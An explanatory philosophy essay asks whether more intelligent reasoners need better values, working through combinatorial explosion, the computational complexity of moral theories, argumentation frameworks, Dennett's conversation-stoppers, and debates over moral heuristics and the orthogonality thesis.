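# Do more intelligent reasoners need better values, and does intelligence converge with morality?

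## What is the claim, and what steps does it take?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether greater intelligence brings greater moral goodness. Kant thought that more rational beings would see more clearly what morality requires and feel more strongly moved to do it. Hume denied this, as Müller and Cannon recount in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). Another argument for a conclusion like Kant's starts from the premise that hard questions involve too many arguments for anyone to examine them all, so every reasoner has to judge which ones deserve attention. If those judgments rest on values, and if a more intelligent reasoner has more arguments to choose among, then it seems to need better values than a less intelligent one. Some people infer that intelligence and morality converge.

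Imagine an accountant deciding whether to report a colleague who has claimed expenses for trips he never made. He is taking other people's money. But he told her in confidence, after she promised to keep quiet, and he has two children and would probably lose his job. Each of these considerations has replies. Perhaps the promise doesn't bind her, because she made it before she knew what he was going to tell her. But she could have asked first, and a promise that lapses as soon as it becomes awkward isn't worth much. Still, maybe nobody can be bound to help hide a wrong that is still going on. The children's hardship would be his doing rather than hers, although she can foresee it. A private warning might stop the fraud and spare them, unless he uses it to hide the evidence.

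Suppose that she starts with five considerations and that every point draws three replies. The first round then has 15 replies, the second has 45, and the sixth has 3,645. She can't stop by appealing to a rule either, because she can ask what justifies the rule. Dennett (1986) described this difficulty in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, a lecture on how people with limited time make moral decisions. He argued that ethical theory seems to ask people to consider all things, and that anyone who tries faces a "combinatorial explosion" of calculation. Adding rules and justifications doesn't help, he argued, because people can always demand more.

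### The argument in six steps

The inference from this predicament to the convergence of intelligence and morality goes as follows.

1. The possible arguments about a hard question multiply exponentially as considerations and replies accumulate.
2. No finite reasoner can examine them all.
3. So a reasoner must select which arguments to examine, and it selects by value judgments about what deserves attention.
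4. A more intelligent reasoner takes on harder problems and generates more arguments, so more depends on its selection.
5. So its values must be better.
6. Better values in this sense are morally better values, or bring morally better values with them.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of several authors, most of whom were arguing for something else. Dennett wanted to show that people need ways of cutting deliberation short. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined theories that judge acts by their outcomes, by rules or by the agent's character. He found that most of the problems these theories pose would take an unrealistic amount of computation, especially for a reasoner who insists on the best answer. He concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible, which supports steps 1 and 2 but doesn't address whether clever machines would be morally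 good.

The nearest source for step 3 is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), which describes values as relevance filters that determine which aspects of an overwhelmingly complex world get any further thought. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the frame problem, which in its broad sense is the problem of finding what is relevant without checking everything. The colour of the receipts never occurs to the accountant, but a reasoner without that kind of filter would have to consider and dismiss an endless list of such details one at a time.

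A puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, which Dennett retells, gives step 4 some support. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who held back get nothing. Holding back looks obviously right until a player wonders whether somebody else might have doubts, and whether the others are wondering the same about her. Hofstadter thought brighter players would spot these reasons for fear sooner, so a group of slower thinkers might well win more money. The puzzle suggests that intelligence generates extra arguments, but it is awkward for the convergence claim because here those arguments make the clever players worse off. A defender could reply that clever players therefore need better judgment about which doubts to ignore. That may be so, but nothing in the puzzle guarantees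 that they have it.

Step 5 has the same gap. "Must be better" can mean that a reasoner needs better values to do well, or that it will in fact have them. A larger ship needs a better pilot but may not get one. Heylighen gives a reason to expect that living things, at least, will get the values they need. He wrote that as evolution produced more intelligent organisms, their value systems also became more complex, adaptive and intelligent. But the process he describes favours fitness, meaning survival, growth and reproduction. An animal that is better at telling food from poison has better values by that measure, though it may be no kinder than its ancestors.

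Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) offer a suggestion for step 6 in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for handling problems that can't be analysed exactly, and they report that most models of wisdom treat concern for others and the common good as central. One possible reason they give for why skill with hard problems would come with concern for others is that looking after the common good is often the most effective way through life's difficulties, even for someone who is thinking only of herself. They tie this to particular circumstances, such as repeated dealings with the same partners or a reputation that third parties care about. Where those are missing, the suggestion gives no reason to expect the two to occur together.

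### The terms

In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially or faster as the number of elements increases. Stenseke's example is a salad bar. One ingredient allows one salad, two allow three, three allow seven, and *n* ingredients allow 2ⁿ − 1. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and a customer imagining one per second would need about 34 years to imagine them all.

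The customer could instead rate each ingredient on its own and take every one that tastes good, which takes only 30 ratings for 30 ingredients. But this rule may put sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, two delicious ingredients that Stenseke says are disgusting together. The rule is an example of a heuristic, a rule or learned tendency that examines only a few possibilities and may miss the best one. Johnson and colleagues add that heuristics often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost", so a reasoner also needs a way to choose among them.

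The salad search is hard because ingredients change each other's taste, not just because there are a billion possible salads. If the tastes simply added up, the quick rule would find the best salad in 30 looks. So step 1 depends on moral considerations interacting in a similar way, and at least some of them do. The accountant's promise counts for a good deal if the fraud is small and already over, but for much less if it is large and continuing, so she can't give the promise a fixed weight and add it to the other considerations.

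The argument requires a distinction between two senses of "value". People usually mean moral values, which are standards for judging what is right or what is owed to others. Heylighen uses the word more widely, for any "systematic preferences" by which someone ranks some options above others, such as preferences about the price, bulk and elegance of things in a shop. Values in this wider sense include search-guiding values, which are standards for judging which thoughts, arguments or actions are worth pursuing, whatever the goal. A burglar, for example, looks for dark windows, overgrown hedges and a quick way out, and avoids houses with dogs. With experience his search-guiding values get better, in that they lead him sooner to what he is after, but this doesn't make him morally better.

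In step 3, "value judgments" need only mean judgments like the burglar's, while step 6 is about moral values. A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to move from one to the other, beyond the fact that both steps use the word "value".

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The accountant wants to keep her job for the salary, and she wants the salary for her family's security. If she wants that security for its own sake, it is a final goal, and the job and the salary are means. Final goals affect which considerations seem worth thinking about. If she had wanted her colleague's position above all, she might have thought hard about the timing of a report and hardly at all about the promise, and she could still have reasoned very well about the timing.

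"Intelligence" is ambiguous too. Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, from general intelligence, which is competence across all cognitive domains, including reasoning about goals and ethics. Their example of the instrumental notion is a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They illustrate the difference by comparing a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with an army general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

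The comparison clearly illustrates the difference in breadth, but it doesn't quite extend to final goals. The general gives up a battle for the sake of the war and never asks whether the war is worth winning. But Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence could ask this, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of human-level AI, proposes that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. Under that definition, a brilliant planner with worthless goals is unintelligent in that respect, and some of the convergence claim becomes true by definition. But this definition leaves open whether excellent planners tend to have decent aims, which is what most people who ask about intelligence and morality want to know.

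### Three readings of "converge"

Someone who accepts all six steps still has to say how tight the connection between intelligence and morality is supposed to be. On the strongest reading, it is a logical necessity, so a highly intelligent agent with bad values is as impossible as a four-sided triangle. Only an argument about what intelligence and morality are could establish this, not examples of clever and decent people, however many there are. One coherent description of a brilliant and wicked agent would refute it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. This contradicts the strongest reading, but one can reject that reading without accepting Bostrom's thesis.

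The need for better values may also depend on the environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version of Bostrom's thesis from a weak one. Under the strong version, nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The weak version requires only that for nearly every pairing there be some environment where it is possible. A similar distinction helps with the claim that intelligence converges with morality. If everyone in a village could read everyone else's plans, a clever villain might soon be stopped, but we could infer little from that about places where plans stay private.

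A looser reading of convergence is that raising a reasoner's intelligence tends to improve its values, other things being equal. This is a causal tendency, so exceptions don't refute it. The best evidence would come from changing intelligence while leaving the rest alone, for instance by giving a randomly chosen half of a group extra training in reasoning and then comparing how the two halves treat other people. Knowing the mechanism would also help. The six steps, if they work, fit this reading best, because they describe a pressure on reasoners with poor values, who waste effort on the wrong arguments and do badly. But this pressure tends to improve values only where something acts on it, such as natural selection, training, or a person's learning from her own mistakes. And if it improves only values of the burglar's kind, the tendency has nothing to do with morality.

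The loosest reading is a statistical correlation in which the more intelligent members of some population also do better on some measure of moral judgment or conduct. This reading is the easiest to check, since it takes only a sample and two measurements, but the hardest to interpret. Good schools might raise both test scores and honesty without either affecting the other. A real causal effect might also leave no visible correlation, for example if intelligence makes people somewhat more honest but also puts them in jobs with more opportunities for fraud. And a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Johnson and colleagues judge in an opinion article that AI systems have become smarter without a matching growth in wisdom, which could be true even if intelligence and wisdom rise together in people. Wisdom in their sense isn't the same as moral goodness, so their judgment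 bears only indirectly on the convergence claim.

All three readings also need an account of what the converging agents would share. The essay *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers a future in which people converge on the right moral view and are also motivated to promote what is good overall. These are separate, since the accountant may work through the replies, conclude that she ought to report her colleague, and then not do it. She would get full marks on a test of moral judgment even though the false claims kept going through.

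## How fast do possible arguments multiply, and can more computing power keep up?

The accountant could try to be thorough by asking what every combination of her considerations supports. As at the salad bar, each new consideration doubles the number of combinations, counting the one that leaves everything out. Twenty considerations give about a million, and sixty give more than a billion billion.

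The number of possible sequences grows in a similar way. Heylighen uses an estimate of about 30 possible moves at each turn of a chess game and about 60 turns in a game, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, lines of play. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. He also calculates that a 500-word answer written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all of these games are absurd and nearly all of the answers are gibberish, so the numbers measure the work of checking every possibility, not the thought needed to find a good answer.

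### What extra power buys

Suppose that a reasoner has *b* options at each step and enough computing power to examine *N* sequences. Looking *d* steps ahead means examining bᵈ sequences, so the furthest she can look is d = log_b(N). If her computing power grows *k* times, she can look this many steps ahead:

log_b(kN) = log_b(N) + log_b(k)

If each step has b options and a reasoner checks every combination, multiplying her computing power by k lets her search log_b(k) more steps, no matter how much power she had before. In chess, with about 30 options per move, a thousandfold increase adds log₃₀(1,000), or about two moves, one for each player. If she is combining yes-or-no considerations, it adds log₂(1,000), or about ten considerations. For Heylighen's 500-word answers, it adds three-quarters of a word.

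Even if her computing power doubled every year, she could weigh only one more consideration each year, or look one chess move further ahead every five years. A program that can examine every line of play for ten moves would need about 7 × 10⁷³ times as much power to examine every line of a whole game. Heylighen adds that computing power can't keep doubling, because chips can't keep shrinking once their parts approach the size of atoms.

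Stenseke makes the same point with his salad bar, though he makes an arithmetic error. Someone who could imagine a billion salads per second would need 13 days to go through all the combinations of 50 ingredients. Ten more ingredients multiply the work by 1,024, so 60 ingredients would take about 37 years. The 2023 version of Stenseke's paper gives 37 billion years, which is correct for one salad per second. The error doesn't undermine his argument, since 90 ingredients would take 39 billion years even at a billion salads per second. A billionfold increase in speed lets the customer handle only about 30 more ingredients in the same time.

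Considering fewer options helps much more than adding computing power. A chess program that can examine 810,000 lines of play can search four moves ahead if it considers all 30 moves at each turn. If it considers only the three most promising moves, it can search twelve moves ahead with the same computing power. Searching that far with all 30 moves would take about 656 billion times as much. But if the best move isn't among the three, the program never finds it. This is good evidence for step 2 and explains why skill at selecting options matters so much, but it doesn't show whether that skill has anything to do with values.

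### Tractable, NP-hard and undecidable problems

A problem can have a large number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. There may be billions of routes between two cities, but a satnav finds the shortest one in a moment without examining them all. Computer scientists therefore classify problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows as the problems get bigger.

A problem is tractable, in the usual technical sense, if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*². Extra computing power helps a lot with such problems. If a problem takes *n*² steps, a thousand times as much power lets us handle one about 32 times as large. But a tractable problem can still be impractical to solve. One that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as tractable, and it needs about 10³⁰ steps even when *n* = 2.

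NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check a "yes" if they have the right evidence. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a large sudoku has a solution, but it is easy to check a completed grid. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

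A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and more computing power doesn't change this.

### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simple model of disputes, the abstract argumentation framework. He ignored the content of the arguments and kept only a diagram, with a node for each argument and an arrow from one argument to another if the first attacks the second. Part of the accountant's problem might look like this:

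- Report: nobody can be bound to help hide a continuing theft, so she should report him.
- Warn: she can talk to him without breaking her promise, so she should warn him privately and let him repay the money.
- Quiet: she promised to keep quiet, so there is nothing she may do.
- Act: she ought to do something to stop the fraud.

Report and Warn attack each other, since she can't follow both. Both attack Quiet, because each describes something she may do. Quiet attacks Act.

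A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack each other and, whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks it back. A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set. It represents a position that someone could defend against every objection and couldn't extend further. The accountant has two preferred extensions, Report with Act and Warn with Act. Quiet belongs to neither, because the only arguments that could defend it are Report and Warn, which both attack it. Act belongs to both, so she can be confident that she should do something before she chooses between Report and Warn.

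With four arguments there are only 16 sets to check, but the general problem is much harder. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, according to *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019), a report on a contest between programs that solve such problems. If the answer is yes, anyone can prove it by presenting an admissible set that contains the argument, since every admissible set is part of some preferred extension.

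Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. To show that it doesn't, a critic has to find a preferred extension that leaves the argument out. Even checking the critic's example is hard, because it requires a second search to rule out any larger admissible set that contains the example.

The difficulty comes from requiring a position to counter the arguments that attack it. *Computing Repairs Under Functional and Inclusion Dependencies via Argumentation* (2023) notes that both questions become tractable if we ask only for the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other. But then Quiet on its own would count as an acceptable position, although it doesn't counter either of the arguments that attack it.

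The accountant's dispute may also never end because, as Dennett complained, people can always demand another justification. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) considers infinite frameworks in which each argument has only finitely many attackers. It sets an upper limit on the difficulty of deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension. That limit lies beyond the whole arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems from decidable ones up through increasingly hard undecidable ones. The problem might be easier than that limit, but nothing in the result suggests that a faster computer would help.

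Dung's model leaves out part of the accountant's difficulty. It starts with a complete list of arguments and attacks, whereas she has to think of them. It also treats all attacks alike, though value-based versions of the model let an argument survive an attack if the argument rests on a more important value than its attacker does.

### Moral theories as computing problems

Stenseke asks what an agent must compute to follow each of the main moral theories. He starts with consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and gives the agent an oracle that instantly reveals how good any outcome would be. Choosing the best single act from a list then takes one question per act. Choosing the best plan of up to two acts is also tractable. But if the agent can combine any number of acts, and the acts affect each other's results, it faces the salad problem again and has to ask about every combination.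 Order matters too, since warning the colleague before reporting him may have very different results from warning him afterwards. Ten possible acts give 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered plans.

Without an oracle, the agent has to work out what its acts are likely to cause. Stenseke models this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. If the agent also has to act repeatedly in a world it only partly sees, finding the best policy for a fixed period is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though the time needed may be enormous. If the period has no end, the problem is undecidable.

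One of his examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. While a babysitter watches one child, another may get into mischief, so the manager has to keep deciding which child to watch next. The general form of this problem is PSPACE-hard, and so is finding a schedule guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one.

Deontological theories judge acts by rules or duties, which may seem easier to follow. A machine with a complete list of situations and the right act for each could look up the answer, but somebody would have to write the list. The Golden Rule is more flexible. If an agent only checks whether it would want others to do the same to it, it needs one check for each pairing of an act with a preference. That is quick, but the rule would then forbid a judge who doesn't want to go to prison from sending anyone there. If the agent checks everyone's preferences instead,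 choosing between two acts would take 80 billion checks for eight billion people with five preferences each. A computer could do that easily, but it would first need to know everyone's preferences.

Some theories ask which rules would be best if everyone followed them. Stenseke treats this as a search for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Some equilibria are easy to find, such as those in which everyone acts on a shared signal like a traffic light, but finding the one with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. The formal logics he examines for reasoning about obligations range from a restricted one that is tractable to one that is undecidable. So following rules isn't always easier than calculating consequences. An earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, also put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent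 complexity classes, and found only hedonism less demanding.

Virtue ethics is concerned with character, which people develop through practice, so here Stenseke asks how hard it is to learn. Suppose that a learner has a million possible definitions of courage and that one of them is correct. According to a standard result, the number of labelled examples that it needs is

(1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

where *H* is the number of definitions, ε is the error rate we are willing to accept and δ is the chance of doing worse than that. If we set both ε and δ at 5%, the learner needs about 340 examples, and another million definitions would add only 14. This time the logarithm is on the learner's side. But it can be NP-hard to find a definition that fits the examples, and somebody has to label them correctly in the first place.

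A learner also needs some assumptions about its world. If every sequence of sunny and rainy days were equally likely, every method of forecasting would be wrong half the time on average. Forecasters do better because real weather has patterns and they look for the right ones. Stenseke thinks the main problem for moral learning is justifying such assumptions rather than doing the computation.

He concludes that a perfect moral machine, one that finds the best answer according to its theory in every case, is impossible. No computer, however powerful, can solve the undecidable problems in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none can always solve the NP-hard ones quickly.

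But this conclusion treats moral theories as procedures for making decisions. As Stenseke acknowledges, consequentialists such as Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their theories as standards for judging acts. They could say that the accountant acts rightly if her choice has the best outcome, whether or not anyone could have calculated that outcome. On that view, the complexity results limit how reliably she can do the right thing, but they don't show that the standard is flawed.

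### When hard problems are easy

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. We shouldn't expect a method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but there may well be one that is fast on nearly all the instances people meet in practice. For example, exact probabilities are easy to calculate in a Bayesian network where each event depends only on the one before it. For some problems, the computing time grows explosively only as one feature grows, so even a very large instance is manageable if that feature stays small. Small enough problems are easy anyway. If the accountant has ten considerations, a computer can list all 1,024 combinations instantly, although this doesn't determine how much her promise is worth.

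Most of Stenseke's results also concern exact solutions. Many NP-hard problems have fast methods that are guaranteed to get within some distance of the best answer, though others, like the kindergarten problem, don't. He mostly sets approximation aside because somebody would have to decide how close is close enough. That is difficult, but people often manage it. For example, an ambulance driver can take a route that is a minute slower than the best one without doing anything wrong, but it would be wrong to arrive an hour late for no good reason.

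A reasoner can also get the right answer without examining every possibility. Suppose a dispute has 40 arguments in 20 separate pairs, and the two arguments in each pair attack each other. Each preferred extension contains one argument from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, preferred extensions. But to find out whether an argument belongs to at least one of them, or to all of them, we only need to look at its own pair, which shows that it belongs to half of them.

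So even if step 2 is true and nobody can examine all the arguments about a hard question, a reasoner can sometimes prove that most of them don't matter instead of guessing. But this works only when the arguments can be weighed separately, and the accountant's can't. For example, how much the children's hardship counts may depend on whether a warning would have been enough. She will have to ignore some combinations of arguments without proof that they are irrelevant.

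## How do moral reasoners stop when they cannot consider everything?

Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right in so far as they promote happiness, objected that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an act will affect the general happiness. Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, replied that there has been plenty of time, the whole past of the human species. People have learned from experience that murder and theft cause misery, so someone tempted to steal doesn't have to investigate the question from scratch. Mill compared these lessons to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables giving the future positions of the sun, moon and stars, which sailors take to sea already calculated.

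Mill called such lessons secondary principles and thought that people could keep improving them. On his view, we need to go back to the first principle, happiness, only when secondary principles conflict. The accountant faces such a conflict, since she can't keep her promise without helping to hide a theft. Mill would have her weigh the effects on everyone's happiness, which his critics said nobody had time to do. But on his view she rarely has to do this, and here she has days to think.

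Dennett thought the almanac was a misleading comparison for three reasons. No ethical theory is nearly as widely accepted as the theory behind astronomers' tables. Astronomers can do the calculations their theory requires, but nobody has ever made a compelling ethical theory computationally tractable for real moral problems. And people never derived their everyday moral rules from a theory. Dennett imagined weather forecasters with a perfect program that needs a month to predict tomorrow's weather. When visitors ask how they produce the daily forecast, the forecasters admit that they look at the maps, apply sayings like "red sky at night", and vote.

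Mill could accept the third point without much damage. People knew that willow bark eased pain long before chemists could explain why. But they could tell whether the pain had gone, and it is often much harder to tell whether a moral decision turned out well. Dennett's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that, seven years later, nobody could say whether the accident had been a good or a bad thing.

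This is why Dennett doubted that moral reasoners could copy chess programs, which ignore most lines of play and estimate how promising the others are. A capture may look good five moves ahead and disastrous seven moves ahead, so programmers have the machine keep looking ahead until the captures stop and the position settles. The estimate may still be wrong, but the game eventually ends with a result. Dennett argued that life has no final result and no reliable sign that things have settled. If the accountant reports her colleague, the result may look bad after a month, when he has lost his job, and good after a year, when the firm has stopped several other frauds.

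I think this argument proves less than it seems to.

Ignorance of an act's remote effects matters less if there is no reason to think they favour one option over another. The accountant can then reasonably base her decision on the effects she can foresee, although she may turn out to be wrong.

Kant's followers don't need to forecast consequences, but they do need to decide which maxim to test. A maxim is the principle behind an act, and it passes Kant's test if the person could will that everyone act on it. The accountant's maxim might be "break promises when they become awkward", "break a promise of secrecy to stop a theft", or "break a promise made in ignorance, to stop a theft by a father of two". All three describe the same decision to report the theft, and they may not all pass the test. Dennett complained that the supply of maxims seems inexhaustible. A Kantian could reply that only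 the maxim the accountant is really acting on counts, but then she has to be honest with herself about which one that is.

### A quarter of a million applications

Dennett imagines a philosophy department that has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier, and every applicant has a right to equal consideration. If a dossier takes 20 minutes to read, one full-time reader would need more than 40 years. Hiring enough readers would use up the money for the award. The department has all the information it needs but can't consider all of it.

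When Dennett put this problem to colleagues, they tended to settle on similar solutions. The department would first apply a few easily checked criteria, such as grades, the number of philosophy courses taken, or even the weight of the dossier. It would then hold a lottery to reduce the pool to 50 or 100 finalists. A committee would read their dossiers carefully and then vote.

This procedure will almost certainly miss the best candidate. Suppose the department skips the first cut and draws 100 names at random from the whole pool. The best candidate has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among them, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is in the top 1% of applicants. Finding an excellent candidate takes far less work than finding the best one. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this approach satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

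Dennett thought that all real decisions work like this, at every scale. When the department meets to choose a procedure, its members have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours, so the chair ignores some people who may have good ideas. Each member also has too many thoughts to follow at once, and blocks some without examining them. Afterwards somebody can always point out what the group should have done.

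The example complicates step 3 of the convergence argument, according to which reasoners use value judgments to choose what to examine. Nobody judges that the dossiers eliminated by the lottery deserve less attention. The department makes its value judgments earlier, when it decides which criteria to use and when to leave the rest to chance. Some of these may be moral. For example, it might refuse to select by parental income because that would be unfair, even if applicants with rich parents tended to do better. But a department that didn't care about fairness could get through the dossiers just as quickly.

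### Conversation-stoppers

Good decisions at the meeting also depend on colleagues who raise relevant points promptly, and on some way of getting them to stop. Dennett used the term "conversation-stopper" for a consideration that ends deliberation. His examples include "But that would do more harm than good", "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". He thought individuals also need conversation-stoppers to end their internal debates.

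A conversation-stopper has to appeal to thoughtful people's reason while discouraging them from reasoning any further. A magic word would fail because they would ask why they should obey it. If the accountant tells herself "I promised", she gives herself a real reason to keep quiet, and she may also be able to stop deliberating and get to sleep.

A conversation-stopper ends demands for further justification, but Dennett thought no rule should be permanently immune to criticism, so he expected only temporary compromises. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts". Dennett suggested that talk of rights might be good nonsense, because the stilts usually keep it above further questioning long enough to be useful. He added that good rules aren't enough, since a person must also think of the right one at the right time and stick to it when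 she meets a clever objection.

The same difficulty arises before any deliberation begins. Most ethical theories imply the same response to a drowning man's cry for help. But people hear of a thousand causes every day and ignore nearly all of them by habit. Dennett compared the problem of drawing attention to a cause, whether among the public or in one person's own thinking, to advertising. The comparison is worrying because advertising works by attracting attention, and the most striking considerations may not be the most important.

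Piper (2018), in *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers*, agrees that these devices are useful in practice but argues that a habit of suspicion towards them has moral and philosophical benefits. The history of slavery shows how it might. Slaveholders argued that abolition would violate their property rights, and anyone who let an appeal to rights settle the matter would never have asked whether one person could own another.

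The forum post *Conversation Halters* is more critical of attempts to cut off debate and recommends treating them as warning signs. Its list includes appeals to absolute certainty, unquestionable authority and permanent unknowability. "Nobody can ever really know" is especially suspect because it could end a discussion of almost anything. "I promised" is better in this respect because it applies only to people who have made a promise. But questioning these appeals also takes time, and someone who wants to break a promise may find it very easy to distrust promises.

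### Are shortcuts second best?

One solution is to rely on simple rules in most situations and examine them when there is time. The philosopher R. M. Hare made this division central to his version of utilitarianism. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles such as "keep your promises" without calculating. At the critical level, they ask what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, and use the answer to choose their principles and to decide what to do when principles conflict.

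Hare called ideal critical thinkers "archangels" and the rest of us "proletarians". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) uses this contrast to raise the possibility that a moral theory is inadequate if ordinary people can't use it to deliberate. Hare's two levels partly answer that worry. But people still have to decide when to switch levels, and they may be most inclined to switch when a rule is inconvenient. Mill conceded that people under temptation find excuses for breaking rules, though he thought every moral theory had this problem.

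Hare's archangel is extremely intelligent, but it also has a perfect capacity for sympathy, through which it takes on everyone's preferences as if they were its own. A being with the same knowledge and no sympathy could use what it knew about people's preferences to exploit them, so the archangel doesn't show that intelligence alone converges with morality.

Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, rejects the idea that shortcuts are a poor substitute for a full calculation. He distinguishes small worlds, in which a person knows every option, outcome and probability, from large worlds, in which she doesn't. In a small world, such as a casino game, she can calculate the expected value of each option:

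EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here each *x* is the value of a possible outcome and each *p* is its probability. The accountant lives in a large world, because she doesn't know how likely her colleague is to repay the money and may not have thought of her best option. She could invent the missing numbers, but then she could get almost any answer she liked. Gigerenzer's example is Pascal's argument that it is rational to bet on God's existence. Atheists have responded to it by choosing numbers that favour disbelief.

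A shortcut can also be more accurate than a complex calculation, as well as quicker. Suppose the philosophy department has records of five earlier fellows and devises a formula to predict success from twenty facts about each. The formula may fit all five perfectly by relying on coincidences, such as their birth months. A rule that uses only grades might predict the next fellow's success better because it leaves out those coincidences.

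Gigerenzer's other argument uses the theory of the second best, from economics. If one of the conditions for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others won't necessarily bring us closer to the ideal. For example, a hospital might know what its treatments cost but be unable to quantify pain. If it calculates the costs more precisely and leaves pain out, its decisions may get worse. This is a good objection to assuming that more calculation always helps, but it doesn't show that calculation usually does harm. Gigerenzer himself holds that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which it's used.

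Gigerenzer also thinks that moral behaviour typically comes from the same heuristics people use in the rest of their social lives. For example, the rule "do what your colleagues do" helps a new employee dress suitably for work, but it also leads her to submit honest expenses in an honest firm and false ones in a corrupt firm. He concludes that changing people's environments can improve their conduct more than trying to change their beliefs or virtues. If so, becoming more skilled at using a heuristic may do little for someone's morals, since a quick learner in the corrupt firm will learn to cheat sooner.

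The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) replied to an earlier essay by Gigerenzer in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*. He agreed that people use heuristics in moral thinking, but put more weight on the moral errors these cause. For instance, "don't lie" is a good rule, but most people would think it a mistake to follow it when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding.

It is easier to show that a heuristic leads to factual errors than to moral ones. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people expect more words in a passage to end in "ing" than to have "n" as their second-last letter. This is impossible, because every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. Moral questions seldom allow such a simple check. Sunstein (2005) replied to his critics that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. That seems right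 when the main theories agree, as they would about someone who refused to miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. But they may well disagree about the accountant, and then we can't say whether "keep your promises" has misled her without taking sides.

Mikhail (2005), in *Moral Heuristics or Moral Competence?*, objected that Sunstein had a theory of performance errors but no theory of moral competence. The distinction comes from linguistics. A tired speaker may say something ungrammatical even though she knows the grammar, but we need to know the grammar to recognise her slip. Mikhail also defended the use of strange cases, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Cognitive scientists often use unfamiliar examples to learn how the mind works, and he thought these cases reveal the hidden structure of moral intuitions.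 They may, but we can know which rule people follow without knowing whether the rule is right.

### Measuring moral shortcuts

To measure how well a shortcut performs, we need something to measure it against. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, simply assume a moral objective and ask how closely an agent with limited resources can approach it. They represent a moral problem as a network of people or other entities, with links between those who affect each other. The model has four main parts:

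- Breadth is the number of entities and links that the agent distinguishes.
- Depth is the number of steps ahead that it considers.
- The resource budget is the amount of computation it can afford.
- Moral regret is the difference in value between the best possible action and the one it chooses.

Their example is an online platform with two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links the two pairs. To reduce polarisation, the platform can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment that fades slowly. The table gives the value of each policy at different depths, and numbers closer to zero are better.

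| Depth | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A platform that looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. But the connector's resentment then spreads through the whole network, so sanctioning only the extremists is better in the long run. The short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the platform puts the extremists and the connector into one category, it has to treat them alike, so it can't choose the better policy however far ahead it looks.

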